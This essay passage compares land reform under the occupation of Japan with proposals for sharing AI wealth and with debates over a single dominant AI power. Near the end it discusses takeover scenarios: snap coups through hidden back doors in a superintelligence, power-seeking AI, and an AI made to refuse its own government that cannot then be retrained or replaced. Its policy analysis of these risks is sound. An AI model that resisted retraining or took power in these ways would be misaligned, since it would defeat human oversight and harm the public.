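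But officials also limit what a ruler can do. The Japanese ministry put its own ideas into the law because SCAP needed the ministry's staff. A government that depends on thousands of local people has to offer terms they will carry out. A hegemon that didn't depend on them could impose a bad settlement as easily as a good one.

The farmers were even harder to replace. Japan's cities were short of food in 1945, and only the people in the villages could grow rice, so driving them off the land could not have improved the harvest.

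In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a similar worry about AI. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed literate workers concentrated in cities, who could strike if the elite ignored them. If robots do all the work, people will no longer be able to put pressure on the elite by striking.

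Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Nearly every rich country pays large sums to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour employers do not value highly. This shows that a society can support people who produce little, but it is only partly reassuring, because old people vote and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. The main dispute is whether a society would continue this support when almost everyone produces little.

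### Removing the date of departure

MacArthur answered to President Truman, who dismissed him in April 1951. The occupation ended a year later, and Japan's own government then decided which reforms to keep. It kept the land reform.

A hegemon might never face such a date, even if it announced one. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be confident of staying in power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who began with a temporary emergency regime could become permanent rulers without having planned to.

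Suppose SCAP had left in 1952 but had assigned an AI to enforce the 1946 law exactly as written. Landlords could not have recovered their fields through a friendly cabinet or a bribed official. But the AI would also have stopped Japan from abolishing its ceiling on farm size in 1970, when machines had made larger fields cheaper to work. The AI might have consulted a stored copy of a mind from 1946, as MacAskill proposes, but that mind would not have known about later machines such as Honda's power tiller.

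If SCAP had told an AI enforcing the reform to accept any change the Diet voted for, a conservative Diet could have returned the land to the landlords. The best instruction would have been to protect the new owners' titles but let the Diet amend the ceiling on landholdings. Japan arrived at something like this without AI, since its constitution required compensation for property the state took and an ordinary act set the ceiling.

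Finnveden and colleagues favour a similar design. They suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A settlement could then, in principle, be both durable and correctable. But the hegemon would choose the approved sources, and it would have to include votes that reduced its own power. The occupation never bound itself by such a rule. It ended because Washington chose to end it, partly to gain Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union.

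A settlement's effects can also last long after people are free to correct it. Japan's farms stayed small long after the rules changed in 1970, because owners had adapted to the old rules and were waiting for developers to buy their land.

### Whether AI capital resembles land

*The Compute Estate*, an essay by vizierprime, compares computing power to land and the people who rent it to tenants. The comparison works for rent, but less well for almost everything that made land reform practical. A firm that runs on another company's AI can lose access or face a higher price, much as a Taiwanese tenant could lose his field when the lease came up for renewal.

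The reformers knew who should get each field, because a tenant was already working it. "Land to the tiller" has no obvious equivalent for a data centre, which could be claimed by the engineers who built it, the people whose writing trained the AI, the town that hosts it, or everyone. The field was also worth little without the tenant's skill and labour, while a data centre run by AI would work just as well whoever owned it.

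Land is easy to divide and does not wear out. A family can live on half a hectare, but it can use a ten-millionth of a data centre only by holding a share in it. Chips also lose value quickly. A family that received $100,000 worth of chips and spent all the income from them would have about $33,000 worth left after five years if the chips lost a fifth of their value each year. Shares in a company that replaces its own equipment would avoid this problem.

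The supply of land is also nearly fixed, so paying landlords a low price could not much reduce the amount of land in Japan. AI capital has to be built, and owners who expect the state to take it will build less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper on public finance, treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. Suppose the stock is worth 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year. The public could take 10 a year starting now and keep the stock constant, or wait ten years and then take 26 a year. The right tax therefore depends on how much people value income now over income later, and a patient society would tax less at first.

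AI capital is easier to share than land in one respect. Restrictions on resale and farm size harmed Japanese agriculture because the owner had to be the farmer, so protecting small owners meant keeping farms small. Shareholders do not have to run the company, so a government could forbid people to sell their shares and firms could still grow.

### Proposals for sharing AI wealth

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each would give people over both the machines and the income. They set aside how the state would raise the money.

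Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public, so the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital gives the shares to the citizens themselves. Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version, in which each citizen owns particular equipment and has a device that can shut it down or destroy it. They admit this "may sound cartoonish" and would carry immense risks, but it would restore something like the power to strike.

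CSIS proposes a modern version of the Homestead Act, under which the United States gave 270 million acres of public land to settlers. The plan would offer training vouchers, require some AI companies with federal support to give their workers equity, and let people share in the value of data about themselves. Companies seeking major federal permits and support for data centres would have to contribute computing power to a local pool, which schools and small businesses could use at below-market rates.

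| | What recipients pay | Who receives | Limits on selling | Control over the asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postwar land reforms | A fixed price, usually in instalments | Tenants already on the land | Bans, or official permission | Full control of particular fields |
| Basic income | Nothing | Everyone | Perhaps a ban on borrowing against future payments | Only through elections |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Nothing | Everyone, through the state | Citizens have nothing to sell | The state votes the shares |
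| Basic capital | Nothing | Everyone | Perhaps limits on selling shares | Citizens vote their own shares, if the shares carry votes |
| Basic capital with shut-off devices | Nothing | Everyone | Not specified | Owners can direct or stop the equipment |
| CSIS homestead plan | Reduced rates for computing power; no price set for equity | Workers, small firms and places with data centres | Not specified | Equity in some firms |

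None of these proposals sets compensation for existing owners, a question that took Korean politicians two years to settle. The CSIS proposal comes closest, because companies would give up some computing power in return for permits and support. The homestead comparison doesn't help with compensation, because the Homestead Act distributed land that the government controlled and took nothing from rich landowners. CSIS acknowledges that this came at the expense of Native peoples. Taiwan's sale of public land is a closer parallel to the Homestead Act than its purchase of private land.

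Most of the proposals pay too little attention to limits on resale. Korean landlords who needed money sold their compensation certificates cheaply to speculators, and poor families could do the same with AI shares in the first bad year. Trammell and Ho accept that many people might save too little or invest badly, though they also see the case for giving people cash and letting them choose. If the shares are meant to keep power widely spread, a sale harms other people as well as the seller, and that harm is a better argument for a ban than the seller's own interest.

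The unit of payment also matters. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035 because the scenario ties it to computing power instead of dollars. Taiwan similarly tied its land bonds to rice, and they held their value while Japan's yen payments became almost worthless.

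A senior South Korean official has already suggested a more modest version, an "AI dividend" paid from the extra tax on chipmakers such as Samsung and SK Hynix. *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dziedzicki, 2026) proposes also taxing the value of the land under their factories.

All these plans work within a single country. SCAP gave Japanese land to Japanese tenants, so the land and its recipients were in the same country. If the United States came to produce nearly all the world's output, as some writers on AI imagine, a dividend for Americans would reach only about 4 per cent of the world's people.

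### Whether one dominant power would be acceptable

The best-known case for dominance is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military and economic advantage, so free countries must stay ahead of authoritarian ones to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race, quotes a similar call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

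A dominant power could also do things that rivals cannot do together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which the winner would forcibly stop every other AI programme. A single power might prevent wars and keep biological weapons out of circulation. Opponents of hegemony often concede these serious advantages. An article in Forethought's newsletter on how weaker states could avoid domination lists war, reckless competition and the spread of dangerous weapons among the costs of having several powers.

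Rendall and colleagues reply that trying to win the race is the greatest danger. The United States might lose, a rival that feared defeat might start a war, or both countries might cut corners on safety and lose control of their AI. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

A state that won dominance through advanced AI might not keep its own form of government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the government that paid for it. An engineer with a hidden back door might be able to do this, so voters who supported dominance by a democracy could end up under a dictator.

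The occupation of Japan offers evidence both for and against an imposed settlement. It brought votes for women and land for tenants within about two years of the surrender, which a divided occupation might not have managed. But the good early reforms were a poor guide to what SCAP would do later. When American interests changed, it turned against the company break-ups and the unions, and the Japanese did not get to vote on either decision.

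Some writers would accept a hegemon only as a caretaker. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes a race for dominance, but says a country that won one should aim to stabilise the world and allow careful reflection on humanity's future. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which the winner gives up its advantage and gives everyone a roughly equal say.

History has a few partial examples of restraint by a dominant power. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker. *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article by Walker based on Bostrom's work, attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain an AI. The United States also returned Japan's sovereignty, though it kept military bases there. In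 both cases it had practical reasons to hold back, since ruling by force would have been expensive and it needed allies. AI could remove that expense, and the victor would no longer need allies.

### What weaker states could ask for beforehand

Japan had almost nothing to bargain with in 1945, because SCAP could refuse whatever the Diet offered. A weaker state dealing with a future hegemon would therefore need terms that still held after it had lost its bargaining power.

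Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in a better position now. Forethought's newsletter names all three, with Britain and Europe, as "middle powers" with influence over AI, because the United States needs their chips, equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. It suggests that they demand access to the best AI models for their companies and armed forces, and that they host data centres and invest in AI companies so that cutting them off would be costly. The middle powers could also keep open the option of supplying China instead, and those with nuclear weapons could make sure the weapons would survive an attack.

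This influence would not last long. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Countries that grew more slowly would fall behind even faster. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's chips, then offer other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten calls this offer "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary, because other countries could do little without the two leaders.

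Forethought's newsletter proposes two ways to make a promise last. America's allies could insist on devices that let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. Or they could demand that the superintelligence refuse to help attack them. The United States might agree, since it could still become as rich as it liked and would gain its allies' cooperation.

The refusal would bind, however, only if the United States could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. That would mean permanently handing military power to the AI, which the newsletter admits might seem insane to Americans. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that the handover was real. They would have to work out who would win if the American government fought its own AI, and they could not learn that by inspecting the software. The newsletter expects that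 the United States would hand over control gradually, with no clear moment when it lost the ability to take control back.
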